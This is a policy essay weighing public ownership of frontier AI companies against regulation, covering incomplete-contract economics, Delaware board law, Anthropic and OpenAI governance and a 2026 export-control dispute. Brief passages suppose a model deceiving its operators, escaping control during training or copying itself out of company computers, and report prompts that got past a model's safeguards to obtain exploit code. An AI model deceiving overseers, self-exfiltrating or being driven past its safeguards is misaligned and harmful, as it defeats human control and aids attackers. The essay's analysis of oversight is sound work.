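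In Hart and colleagues' model, *e* is effort spent on cutting costs and *i* is effort spent on improving quality. Cost-cutting saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*, while improvements are worth *β(i)* after their running costs. λ is the fraction of an idea's value that the government cannot get without the manager. Each person stops adding effort when one more dollar of it returns exactly one dollar to them.

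| Who decides | Cost-cutting stops when | Quality improvement stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2) β′(i) = 1 |

The economic case for public ownership is that the private owner's condition for cutting costs leaves out the damage, *b*. The λ/2 in the public manager's conditions is the case against it.

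### A worked example with safety effort

Suppose that no rule fully describes safety, and that the manager of an AI company could develop two ideas. The first is a shortcut in internal testing. It would take $30 million of effort to develop, save $100 million and add $90 million of expected harm to the public, for a net loss to society of $20 million. The second is a better way to detect when a model deceives its operators. It would take $40 million of effort and be worth $100 million, for a net gain of $60 million.

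| Who decides | Testing shortcut | Detection method | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for society | Rejected | Developed | +$60 million |
| Private owner | Developed, for a return of $100 million | Developed, for a return of $50 million | +$40 million |
| Public manager, easy to replace (λ = ½) | Rejected, as the return would be $2.5 million | Rejected, as the return would be $25 million | $0 |
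| Public manager, impossible to replace (λ = 1) | Rejected, as the return would be $5 million | Developed, for a return of $50 million | +$60 million |

With these numbers, the private owner does more good than the replaceable public manager, despite taking the dangerous shortcut. Public ownership does better if its managers are very hard to replace, or if nobody has a valuable safety improvement to develop. In the second case, the private owner would cost society $20 million and the public manager would cost it nothing. Hart and colleagues likewise conclude that, in general, public ownership is better when the damage from cost cuts nearly equals the savings, and either quality improvements matter little or public employees have nearly as much reason as private owners to make them.

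The case for public ownership may be stronger for frontier AI than the example suggests. In the model, the private owner develops the detection method because the government, as the customer, pays for it. But many of the people a dangerous AI system could harm are not customers of the company that made it, so the company might earn nothing by protecting them. In that case, the private owner would take the shortcut and skip the detection method, leaving society $20 million worse off. Under either kind of public manager, society would be no worse off than with no change, provided the government valued safety. Hart and colleagues also assume that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves, but a serious AI accident could do far more damage than the cut saved.

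If the law banned the shortcut and inspectors could enforce the ban, a private company that was paid for the detection method would reach the ideal $60 million without a public owner. Ownership has an advantage only where nobody can write or enforce such a rule.

### Evidence from ambulances, nursing homes and prisons

Stockholm's ambulance service is an unusually good test of the model because chance largely determines whether a patient gets a public or a private ambulance. *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) found that private ambulances cost less and did better on measures in the contract, such as response time. But their patients had a 1.4% higher risk of dying within three years, which adds up to 420 more deaths a year. The private companies seem to have saved money on staff quality. These results are close to what Hart and colleagues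 predicted.

By contrast, Bergman and co-authors found that privatisation in Swedish elderly care, with the competition it brought, reduced mortality between 1990 and 2009. Hart and colleagues had expected competition to help where customers can judge quality and go elsewhere. AI developers compete hard, and a business customer can tell whether a model writes reliable code, but the customer has much less reason to find out whether the developer guards the model against theft by a foreign government.

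Better contracts might also achieve what public ownership does. Stockholm has since changed its requirements for ambulance companies. Tyrefors leads an IFN research project, *Procure Better*, on whether stricter terms and buyers with more expertise can overcome the quality problem.

### Why AI might be a good candidate for public ownership

Frontier AI changes faster than legislatures usually act. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which scored 25% on a difficult mathematics test. Its predecessor, released only months earlier, had scored 2%. A controlling owner could respond to a jump like that within days.

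Some of the most important decisions also come before anyone outside the company sees the model. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that thieves could steal a model while the company is still using it only internally, its developers could misuse it, or a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before its training is complete. A review shortly before release would come too late to prevent any of these. A public owner could act during training and could use the company's experts, whom government agencies struggle to hire.

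However, a regulator can place people inside a company without buying it. Hart and colleagues describe a 1990 contract under which Nashville kept three government employees permanently in a privately run prison to monitor it. Such monitoring doesn't always work. At a private immigration detention centre in New Jersey, the operator told guards not to share information with the federal officials on site, and the government failed to enforce the contract even when the operator clearly broke it. Frontier AI may be easier to monitor than prisons in one respect, because so few companies build it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this small number means the law can follow their work without a huge increase in government capacity.

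Hart and colleagues' other examples suggest that the answer depends on what kind of thing an AI model is. They would leave weapons production to private companies, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform and private suppliers have strong reasons to innovate. They would keep the armed forces public, because a private owner of nuclear weapons could use any gap in its contract to extort money from the government. The government might have to wait for a clear breach before acting against a contractor, whereas it can dismiss a general as soon as it suspects treason.

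Buyers can specify and test a model's skill at programming, as they can a weapon's range, but its willingness to obey its operators is much harder to specify. If a developer's internal models became powerful enough to threaten the state, the company would resemble a private army more than an arms manufacturer, and the case for public control would be strong.

### Who argues for public AI on safety grounds?

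An old forum post, *Should We Nationalize AI Development?*, makes the plainest claim that ownership can replace oversight. It proposes hiring the AI companies' researchers into a single autonomous agency "to get everyone on the same team, not to police the research process." The plan is appealing because people on one team have no rivals to race against. One commenter agreed that it had advantages but saw several huge disadvantages for safety.

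Public ownership still appeals to people who want to end the race. *The Left Should Start Taking AI Capabilities Seriously* describes some form of nationalisation as appealing because it could prevent a coordination failure, but recognises that AI could also go wrong for purely technical reasons. A single owner could give its researchers more time to solve a technical problem, but owning the company would not in itself solve it.

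Security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) make a fuller case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They propose turning OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if the companies fail financially. Research would move into national laboratories under congressional oversight. Local or regional public bodies would run the data centres like water utilities, with "strict regulation" of what they charge. The laboratories would no longer need to impress investors, so they could limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public.

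Schneier and Sanders would also match researchers' pay to the civil service's and let those who objected leave. In Hart and colleagues' terms, this would remove much of the staff's reward for good ideas, including those about safety. Schneier and Sanders rely instead on the companies' original mission to attract people who care about the public interest.

They are much less enthusiastic about shares. Two months earlier, in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they had argued that owning half of each AI company would give the government a reason to remove regulations and suppress competition. They preferred publicly built models that would compete with private ones and complement direct regulation. The two essays are consistent because a public laboratory with no shareholders has no share price to protect, whereas a company half-owned by the government still has to make a profit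 for its other shareholders.

*An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) also argues for publicly accessible AI models that governments or other public bodies would fund and govern. These models would give people an alternative to private AI but would not limit what private developers could do, even though the paper's title suggests they could replace regulation.

Other supporters of public projects also want strict controls. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests public ownership of significant fractions of large AI companies, but its first priority is to prevent anyone from building AI smarter than humans. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a project run jointly by the United States and its allies. Training the most powerful models in one place, under several governments, would probably be safer and more secure against theft than leaving it to companies.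 But the paper proposes domestic regulation alongside the project. It also warns that a purely national project would concentrate power that a government could misuse to undermine democracy.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should take over AI development, but asks what would make a takeover safe. The list looks much like regulation. It includes compulsory reports of dangerous abilities, internal auditors, protection for whistleblowers, and a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to forbid the training of a new model. Even under complete public ownership, someone would still have to check the people who build the models.

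### How much of the company, and what kind of government?

Hart and colleagues' argument depends on the owner's right to approve or reject the manager's plans. A passive 5% shareholder has no such right. In the worked example, the other owners would still take the testing shortcut, which would bring the company $70 million after the cost of the effort and cause the public $90 million of harm. The government's share of the gain would be $3.5 million, which would slightly compensate the public for the danger without reducing it.

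A majority owner could reject the shortcut if it cared enough about the harm. A government with 51% of the shares would receive $51 million of the $100 million saving. It would refuse if it counted the full $90 million of harm, but approve if it counted only half, perhaps because much of the harm would fall on foreigners or come after the next election. Hart and colleagues' basic model leaves out this undercounting by assuming that the official in charge perfectly represents society.

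Defenders of ownership can reply that a government this careless would also regulate badly. Laffont argues more generally that any flaw in how a government manages its own company reappears when it regulates a private one. But ownership still adds a financial incentive, because a careless regulator with no stake does not receive $51 million for approving the shortcut.

Corruption gives defenders a better argument. Hart and colleagues found that a corrupt politician might privatise too much, because people would pay a larger bribe to own a business securely than to get a manager's job that the government can take away. Favouritism towards public employees leads instead to too much public ownership. So dishonest politicians do not always strengthen the case for private companies, although an AI company with a government shareholder could give them opportunities for both bribery and favouritism.

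Supporters of a small stake could still point to the information that comes with a board seat. Suppose a government director learned that a model had tried to copy itself out of the company's computers. Even if the government held only 5% of the votes, the director could warn the rest of the board and, if the law allowed it, tell a regulator. But stopping the model against the company's wishes would still require a regulator with the power to do so.

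## What can a government shareholder or director do, and what can only a regulator do?

Shareholders almost never vote on whether to release a product. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts the board of directors in charge of a company's business. The board chooses the chief executive and leaves most product decisions to managers. A government that bought shares in either company to influence its models would have to work mainly through the board, so its power would depend on how many directors it could choose and what the law let them do.

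### What shareholders can block

Besides electing directors, shareholders of a Delaware company vote on most mergers, the sale of nearly all of the company's assets, and changes to its charter, the founding document that sets out the rights of each class of share. The board has to propose a merger, sale or charter change first, so shareholders can reject one but can't start one.

With 5% of the votes, a government could not block any of these decisions alone. It could tip a close vote, and it could ask to inspect company records if it had a proper purpose, such as investigating possible mismanagement. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025 to cover mostly formal documents, such as board minutes and the papers directors receive. The government usually could not see a model's raw test results unless managers had shown them to the board.

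A government with exactly 50% of the votes could block a merger or a charter change, but it could not replace a hostile board by itself, because a tied election elects nobody and the sitting directors stay in office. Even with a majority, it could not fill seats that the charter reserved for someone else.

A golden share can come closer to a regulator's power to prohibit. Delaware law lets a company's charter give one special share a veto over almost any decision the charter names, which could include releasing a model above a stated level of risk. But if the company ran the tests that measured the risk, it would control whether the veto applied. And if a new danger emerged that the charter did not mention, the government would need the company's agreement to extend the veto, whereas a legislature can extend a law without that agreement.

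### What a government director owes the company

In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a director of both a parent company and its subsidiary owes full loyalty to each. Under the same fiduciary duty, a government official on an AI company's board would owe full loyalty to the company. If the Treasury told its director to support selling a model to the army at a loss, the director could not vote for the sale just because the Treasury wanted it.

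The duty still leaves directors plenty of room for caution. Delaware courts rarely second-guess directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal conflict. A director could oppose a release because a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive away customers. The director would find it harder to justify opposing a profitable release that endangered only people who could never sue the company or stop buying from it, unless a law such as the Sanders bill protected the director.

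Directors must also keep the company's secrets. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), Delaware's Court of Chancery said that a shareholder can generally see what its director sees if everyone understands that the director represents that shareholder, which would help a government learn what its director knows. But the court also said that a board can withhold its legal advice from a director once the board and the director are openly in conflict. A director who gave test results to an agency preparing a case against the company could be sued for disloyalty, unless the company had agreed to this in advance or a law required it.

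Conflicts of interest would sometimes keep the government's director out of board discussions. Directors with a conflict usually disclose it and abstain, because a court may examine the board's decision more strictly if they take part. The government would be on the other side when the board discussed a federal contract, the company's answer to a subpoena or its lobbying on an AI bill. The government's director would therefore probably miss the discussions a regulator would most want to hear.

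Regulation would strengthen a cautious director's position. Delaware directors may not knowingly make a company break the law, even if breaking it would be profitable. If a statute banned the release of models that failed a certain test, a director outvoted nine to one on safety could point out that the other nine could not lawfully approve the release of such a model. Without the statute, the director could only try to persuade them.

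Regulation does not relieve a board of its own responsibilities. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The company argued that it had followed food-safety rules and that inspectors had visited its plants. The court replied that this did not show the directors had any system of their own for monitoring food safety.

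### What changes in a public benefit corporation

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies that pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, says that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

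This lets a cautious director vote to delay a profitable model because it endangers people outside the company, without having to show that the delay would eventually increase profits. But the other directors are equally free to balance profit and safety differently, and a court will generally accept any informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could have made.

The people in danger can't enforce the balancing duty. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe them no duty on account of the public purpose. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A government with 5% could therefore sue and argue that the directors had ignored the public, but it would probably lose if they had considered the danger and decided to go ahead.

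### Where a government would sit at Anthropic

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, when it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone, including a government, can now buy its Class A shares, but these carry little power. A single Class F share, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, has 50.1% of the vote on general matters, which leaves 49.9% for all the Class A shares together. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the filing's warning that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

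A government could therefore buy every Class A share and still be outvoted whenever most of the founders agreed. If most of them can't agree, their votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. They lose these votes if the group falls below three of the seven founders for 90 days.

A 5% stake in Anthropic would be expensive and carry little voting power. At the closing price on 20 November, 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, were worth about $75 billion. Roughly a third of Anthropic's stock is Class N, which has no vote except where the law requires one. So a government whose 5% stake was all in Class A shares would have about 7.5% of that class and a little under 4% of the general vote. If it took Class N shares instead, it would have no general vote, like Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After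 the IPO*.

The general vote fills only three of Anthropic's seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Directors appointed by the trust have held a majority since April 2026, when the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The founders or the trust would have to choose a government director, unless Anthropic changed its charter to create another seat.

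A place on the trust might be worth more to a government than a seat on the board, because the trust can remove the directors it elects. But the existing trustees choose new trustees, and the trust cannot itself stop a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, so they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the founders and employees, voting together, can also overrule the trust.

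Even the Sanders bill would fit this share structure awkwardly. It would give the public fund matching shares of each class, but the founders' share and the trust's share are single shares with special powers. If the fund received a second copy of the trust's share, it could presumably tie the vote for the trust's four seats, which would let it block new directors but not choose them.

### Where a government would sit at OpenAI

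Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove all of the operating company's directors. The foundation owned about 26% of the company at the time, and Microsoft owned about 27%. A government with a 5% stake would get a director only if the foundation agreed, and the foundation could later remove that person.

The power to stop a release lies with the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board, which can require OpenAI to add safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A government director on the operating company's board would not automatically sit on the committee or vote on its decisions. On safety and security matters, the operating company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, so a government director would have to disregard shareholders' financial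 interests, including any interest the Treasury had in a higher share price.

OpenAI made commitments on these points to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who were deciding whether to oppose its restructuring. Neither state owned shares, but the attorneys general had legal power over a charity's assets and used it to secure stronger safety terms than a 5% shareholder could have demanded.

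### A high-risk release, step by step

Suppose a developer tests a new model and rates it as high risk because it could help criminals break into computer networks. The managers want to release it in two weeks anyway. The company has ten directors and one vote per share, no law forbids the release, and company policy lets the chief executive decide.

A passive 5% holder might not hear about the test results before the release. Securities rules discourage a listed company from giving important information to one investor unless it tells everyone or the investor promises to keep it confidential. If the holder did hear, it could write to the board or ask for records. The company would have five business days to answer a request for records before the holder could go to court, and the case would probably last well beyond the release date. The holder could also sell its shares, but that would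 not make the model any safer.

One director among ten could act within days, provided the managers told the board. The director could ask for the full test results and argue for a delay. If the other nine tried to approve the release in writing without meeting, the director could force a meeting by refusing to sign, because Delaware requires every director to consent to a decision made that way. At the meeting the director would lose nine to one, and could then record a dissent or resign.

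A government with half of the shares and five of the ten directors could tie any vote, but a tie would not stop the release. The chief executive already has permission, so the five directors would need a sixth vote to withdraw it. If company policy required the board to approve every high-risk release, a tie would block the release. The government's power would depend on a policy it might not have read before buying its shares. A government that held half of the company should therefore insist on this approval rule before any dangerous model exists.

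A regulator that can issue emergency orders could stop the release within hours of learning about the tests. The company could then ask a court to suspend the order. But some statutes require a regulator to give notice and hold a hearing first, which could take months. A regulator that relies on the company's reports may also learn of the danger no sooner than the public. A law can deal with both problems by requiring developers to report dangerous test results and wait for the regulator's answer before release.

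### How the powers compare

The table assumes that the 50% holder has half of the board and that the regulator has the full powers a legislature could give it.

| Power | Passive 5% holder | One director in ten | 50% holder | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Can seek some formal records, through a court if necessary | Sees board papers and can question managers | Has the same access through its directors | Can demand documents and test models |
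| Prohibition | None | One vote | Can block board approval but can't order managers to stop | Can order the company to stop |
| Fines | None | None | None | Can fine the company or ask a court to |
| Companies covered | One | One | One | Every company within the law's reach, including foreign and open-weight developers |
| Public reasons | Owes none | Must usually keep discussions confidential | Owes none unless a law requires them | Usually has to give them, with exceptions for secrets |
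| Appeal to courts | Rarely needed, as the holder can't give orders | Shareholders can sue for breach of duty | Other shareholders may be able to sue if it abuses its control | The company can usually challenge an order |
| Rights for injured third parties | None | None | Normally none | Depends on whether the law lets them complain or sue |

The European Commission has most of the regulator's powers over general-purpose models, but no US federal agency does. Even a regulator with all of them would struggle with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It can fine the developer or tell hosting services to remove the files, but it can't recall copies people have already made, so the rules for these models have to apply before release. A government shareholder could help at that stage if it owned part of the developer.

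Neither government ownership nor regulation guarantees compensation for people harmed by a model, who would normally sue the developer under ordinary injury law. A regulator's published findings might help them prove their case, but a government director's objections would probably stay in confidential minutes. As a shareholder, the government would not normally have to pay them, because shareholders usually risk only the money they invested.

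### The export-control dispute with Anthropic

The US government owned no shares in Anthropic when it forced the company to take two models off the market in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

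The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards. Given these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

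The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a way to reach the full cyber abilities of Mythos, and quotes an official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source close to Anthropic told the broadcaster that officials had asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes without explaining why, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the order removed one company's model but left the same ability available elsewhere.

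The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order stretched laws about transferring sensitive technology to cover merely using a model. The 2018 act also exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual law on judicial review, so Anthropic would have had fewer grounds for an appeal than most regulated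 companies have.

The department let a group of American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He warned that the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The government therefore gained continuing influence over Anthropic's future models without buying a share.

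Amazon was already a major investor in Anthropic when its researchers found the problem, apparently while testing the release as a business partner. But Amazon's investment gave it no power to take the model down. The government had that power, or at least claimed it, and Anthropic complied.

### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, and OpenAI limited the model without being ordered to. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos.

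The limited release began on 26 June with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). The Information reported that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it was acting at the government's request and objected to making such a process the long-term default. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing institute, then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July.

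The White House denied that it had given OpenAI permission. In Axios's later story, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release models. The official cited the June executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing. But the same administration had just forced a competitor's models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than advice.

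These episodes weaken one argument for public ownership, that the government needs shares to influence a dangerous release, but they do not show that existing law is adequate. The Anthropic order was binding but covered one company, and the OpenAI request was not binding, so neither was regulation in the sense of general rules. Because the order was secret, other developers could not learn from it how to avoid one themselves. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

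The same powers could also help the government obtain shares. *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* (Harvey, 2026) cites a Semafor report that senior officials had discussed taking stakes in AI companies before the dispute with Anthropic. A company that can lose its best product in one evening has a strong reason to stay on good terms with those officials. A statute with published tests and a right of appeal would reduce that pressure. None of these accounts reports that anyone linked the restrictions to a request for shares.

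### What ownership could still add

Early information is the most plausible benefit of a board seat, but the government already gets some of it without one. OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before its launch. Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, and has since promised designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. These arrangements mostly cover finished or nearly finished models. A director might learn months earlier that a company planned to train a much larger model, cut its safety staff or let a new system run its internal research.

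A board seat might also last longer than voluntary access. A company can withdraw its cooperation after a quarrel, but it can't simply exclude a director whom a shareholder has a legal right to appoint. But managers decide much of what the board sees, so a director who doesn't know what to ask might learn less than a CAISI engineer with access to the model.

Besides gathering information, a government that controlled the board could replace a reckless chief executive or move computing power from a new product to safety research. But owning even half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would not give it that control.

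Resident inspectors, like the ones Nashville placed in a privately run prison, could give the government much of the early knowledge it would get from a director. Anthropic already plans to accept embedded outside evaluators, according to Mowshowitz. Unlike a director, a government inspector would owe no loyalty to shareholders, and a statute could require inspectors to report what they find.

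## Does owning shares make a government a weaker regulator?

A safety order that delays an AI model also delays the revenue its developer expected from it. This lowers the value of the company's shares, including any the government owns. Regulators keep the same powers, but the officials who manage the government's shares now have a reason to object when regulators use those powers.

A falling share price weakens regulation only if someone in the government cares about the loss and can influence the regulator. The government's interests as shareholder and regulator conflict only over rules that cost the company more than they save it, because a sensible shareholder would welcome a rule that stopped the company from ruining itself.

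### Who has raised the objection about AI

Critics raised this conflict of interest as soon as the talks about public stakes became known. The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* describes a government that owns shares in a company it regulates as "both shareholder and referee", and attributes the objection to critics quoted by the news outlet NOTUS. In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argued that regulators might hold back from enforcing a rule that would make a government-backed company less valuable, and that a government office buying AI services might favour a company the government partly owned.

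Huddleston and DeHaven want light regulation for the whole industry, and they object to a government having a financial interest in some companies doing better than others. Nat Purser, who advises on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, is more worried about safety. *The Shareholder's Brake*, a newsletter article by scenarica about the OpenAI offer, paraphrases Purser as warning that the government might treat safety violations leniently to protect the value of its shares.

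Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that the government would become too powerful. In *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*, he said that the stake would give the government "greater control" over a leading technology sector. Thierer and Purser could both be right, because a president could press a part-owned company to serve political goals, as Huddleston and DeHaven also expect, while sparing it a costly safety rule.

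The scenarica newsletter gives the most detailed account of how enforcement might soften without anyone deciding to "go easy on the labs." It imagines a fund manager in the meeting where officials decide whether to hold back a model. The manager's job is to earn returns, so he or she legitimately points out how much the delay would cost the fund. Regulators might resist this pressure once, but over a hundred decisions they might give way a little.

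According to the newsletter, this makes AI different from banks, carmakers and oil fields, where the regulator and the shareholder both want a healthy business. That underrates the conflict in older industries, where an order to recall a car or clean up a power station's smoke also lowers the owner's profits. Researchers can therefore test the objection by studying how governments have treated polluters and telephone companies that they owned. For AI, the critics are making predictions, and none cites a case in which a regulator went easier on an AI company because the government owned shares in it.

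### What a delay would cost the government

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in a funding round in March 2026, so a 5% public stake would be worth $42.6 billion. If a safety agency held back a new model for six months and the company's value fell by 10%, the stake would lose about $4.3 billion. scenarica, which uses the same example, puts the loss at "more than two billion dollars", about half the correct figure.

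A 10% fall is large for a six-month delay. Even if the order postponed all of OpenAI's future profits by six months, and investors discounted those profits at 10% a year, the company would lose less than 5% of its value, and the government's shares would lose about $2 billion. An order that held back a single model would normally postpone only some of the profits. For the company to lose 10%, customers would have to leave for competitors, or investors would have to expect more delays.

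The $4.3 billion would affect the decision only if officials care more about a loss to the government than about an equal loss to private investors. A regulator who weighed all the costs and benefits of a delay would count the losses of OpenAI's private shareholders even if the government owned nothing. Transferring 5% of the shares to the public would change who bore the loss but not its size. Officials probably do care more about the government's losses, since they have to find the government's money and answer to voters for it.

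### The government already shares in profits through tax

A government takes part of a company's profits in tax even if it owns no shares, so it already loses money when a safety rule makes the company less profitable. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, shareholders keep 79 cents of each dollar of fully taxed profit. If OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is what investors would pay for all its future profits after tax, those profits are worth $852 billion ÷ 0.79, or about $1,078 billion, before tax. The government's 21% would then be worth about $226 billion, more than five times the value of a 5% stake.

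| | No shares | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of future tax | $226 billion | $226 billion | $226 billion |
| Value of shares | $0 | $43 billion | $426 billion |
| Total | $226 billion | $269 billion | $652 billion |
| Loss if profits fall by 10% | $23 billion | $27 billion | $65 billion |

By this calculation, a 5% stake increases the government's financial interest in OpenAI by about a fifth, and a 50% stake nearly triples it. If a tax claim of $226 billion has not stopped the government from holding back models, another $43 billion might not make much difference. The figures also weaken scenarica's case for taxing AI companies instead of owning them. The newsletter argues that "a taxing state can still afford to say no", but a government that relies on tax from AI companies also has a reason to want them to grow.

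The calculation assumes that OpenAI will eventually pay the full 21% on all its profits, and that investors and the government discount future profits the same way. It also leaves out state taxes and the taxes that shareholders and employees pay. Deductions, tax credits and past losses can reduce a company's tax bill for years. If OpenAI paid an average of only 10%, the government's tax claim would be worth about $95 billion, and a 5% stake would increase its total financial interest by 45%.

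Competition makes a larger difference. Suppose the government delays OpenAI's model and all the lost business goes to Anthropic and Google, which earn the same profit on it. The government collects as much tax as before, but its OpenAI shares still lose $4.3 billion, so the shares are its only financial reason to spare OpenAI the delay. This supports Huddleston and DeHaven's fear that a government shareholder would favour one company over another.

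If every leading American developer gave the government a 5% stake, as OpenAI suggested, the government would have little reason to favour any of them. When OpenAI lost business to Anthropic and Google, the government's gains on their shares would roughly offset its losses on OpenAI's. But the shares would give it a stronger reason to oppose a rule that slowed all of these developers at once, or that sent their customers to foreign companies or to models that anyone can download.

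### Would officials care more about shares than about tax?

Officials may focus more on shares than on future tax, even when the tax is worth more. Shares in a listed company have a price every trading day, while nobody publishes a daily estimate of the tax OpenAI will pay over the next 20 years. If a safety order lowered the share price, reporters could calculate the public's loss the same day. A fund that owns the shares also has managers whose job is to protect their value.

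The loss would be even more visible if people held the shares in their own accounts. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), one possibility was to put the stake into Trump accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children. Parents could then see their child's account lose money after a regulator delayed a model, but they would not see the tax revenue the Treasury lost because of the same delay.

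However, $4.3 billion is less than a thousandth of what the federal government spends in a year. An engineer who tests models for the government would gain nothing personally if OpenAI's shares rose, and might lose their career if a model they had approved caused a disaster. Public ownership could also make politicians more careful, because voters would blame them for an accident at a company the government partly owned. Which of these motives is stronger depends on how officials behave, which can't be calculated from the size of the stake.

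### Can a government regulate itself?

In *Can the government regulate itself?* (National Affairs, 1977), the political scientist James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal thought that a government agency would often find it harder to change how another agency behaves than to change how a private company behaves.

*Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (Koppell, 1998) describes four obstacles to regulating public bodies. First, a regulator often can't cut off another agency's money. The government could threaten to stop Medicare payments to a private hospital, but that threat would not work on a veterans' hospital, which gets its budget separately. Second, public bodies have other goals that they can use as excuses. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity company, had a worse environmental record than most private utilities, but its mission was to sell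 cheap power to poor people. Third, one agency usually has no control over another's staff or structure. Fourth, an agency in trouble can find allies elsewhere in government, and the courts may refuse to settle a dispute between two parts of the same government.

Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". People who wanted more regulation might therefore have to leave the daily running of businesses in private hands. On this view, public ownership is a reason to expect less effective rules, which reverses the substitution argument and gives people who want strict AI regulation a reason to oppose a public stake.

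Koppell objected that Wilson and Rachal had given examples of public bodies that resisted regulation, but had not shown that private companies resisted any less. A threat to stop payments to a private hospital isn't very credible either, because it would hurt the hospital's patients. Companies can also spend money on politics in ways that public agencies can't.

To test the claim, Koppell compared 16 published case studies, half about public bodies and half about private companies. He found no stark difference. Regulators relied on penalties in six of the eight cases in each group. They worked cooperatively with four of the public bodies and two of the private companies, which might mean that regulation worked better or that the regulators had grown too friendly. Courts were active in four of the public cases and two of the private ones, the opposite of what Koppell had expected from Wilson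 and Rachal's work. He stressed that 16 cases chosen from other people's research can't settle the question.

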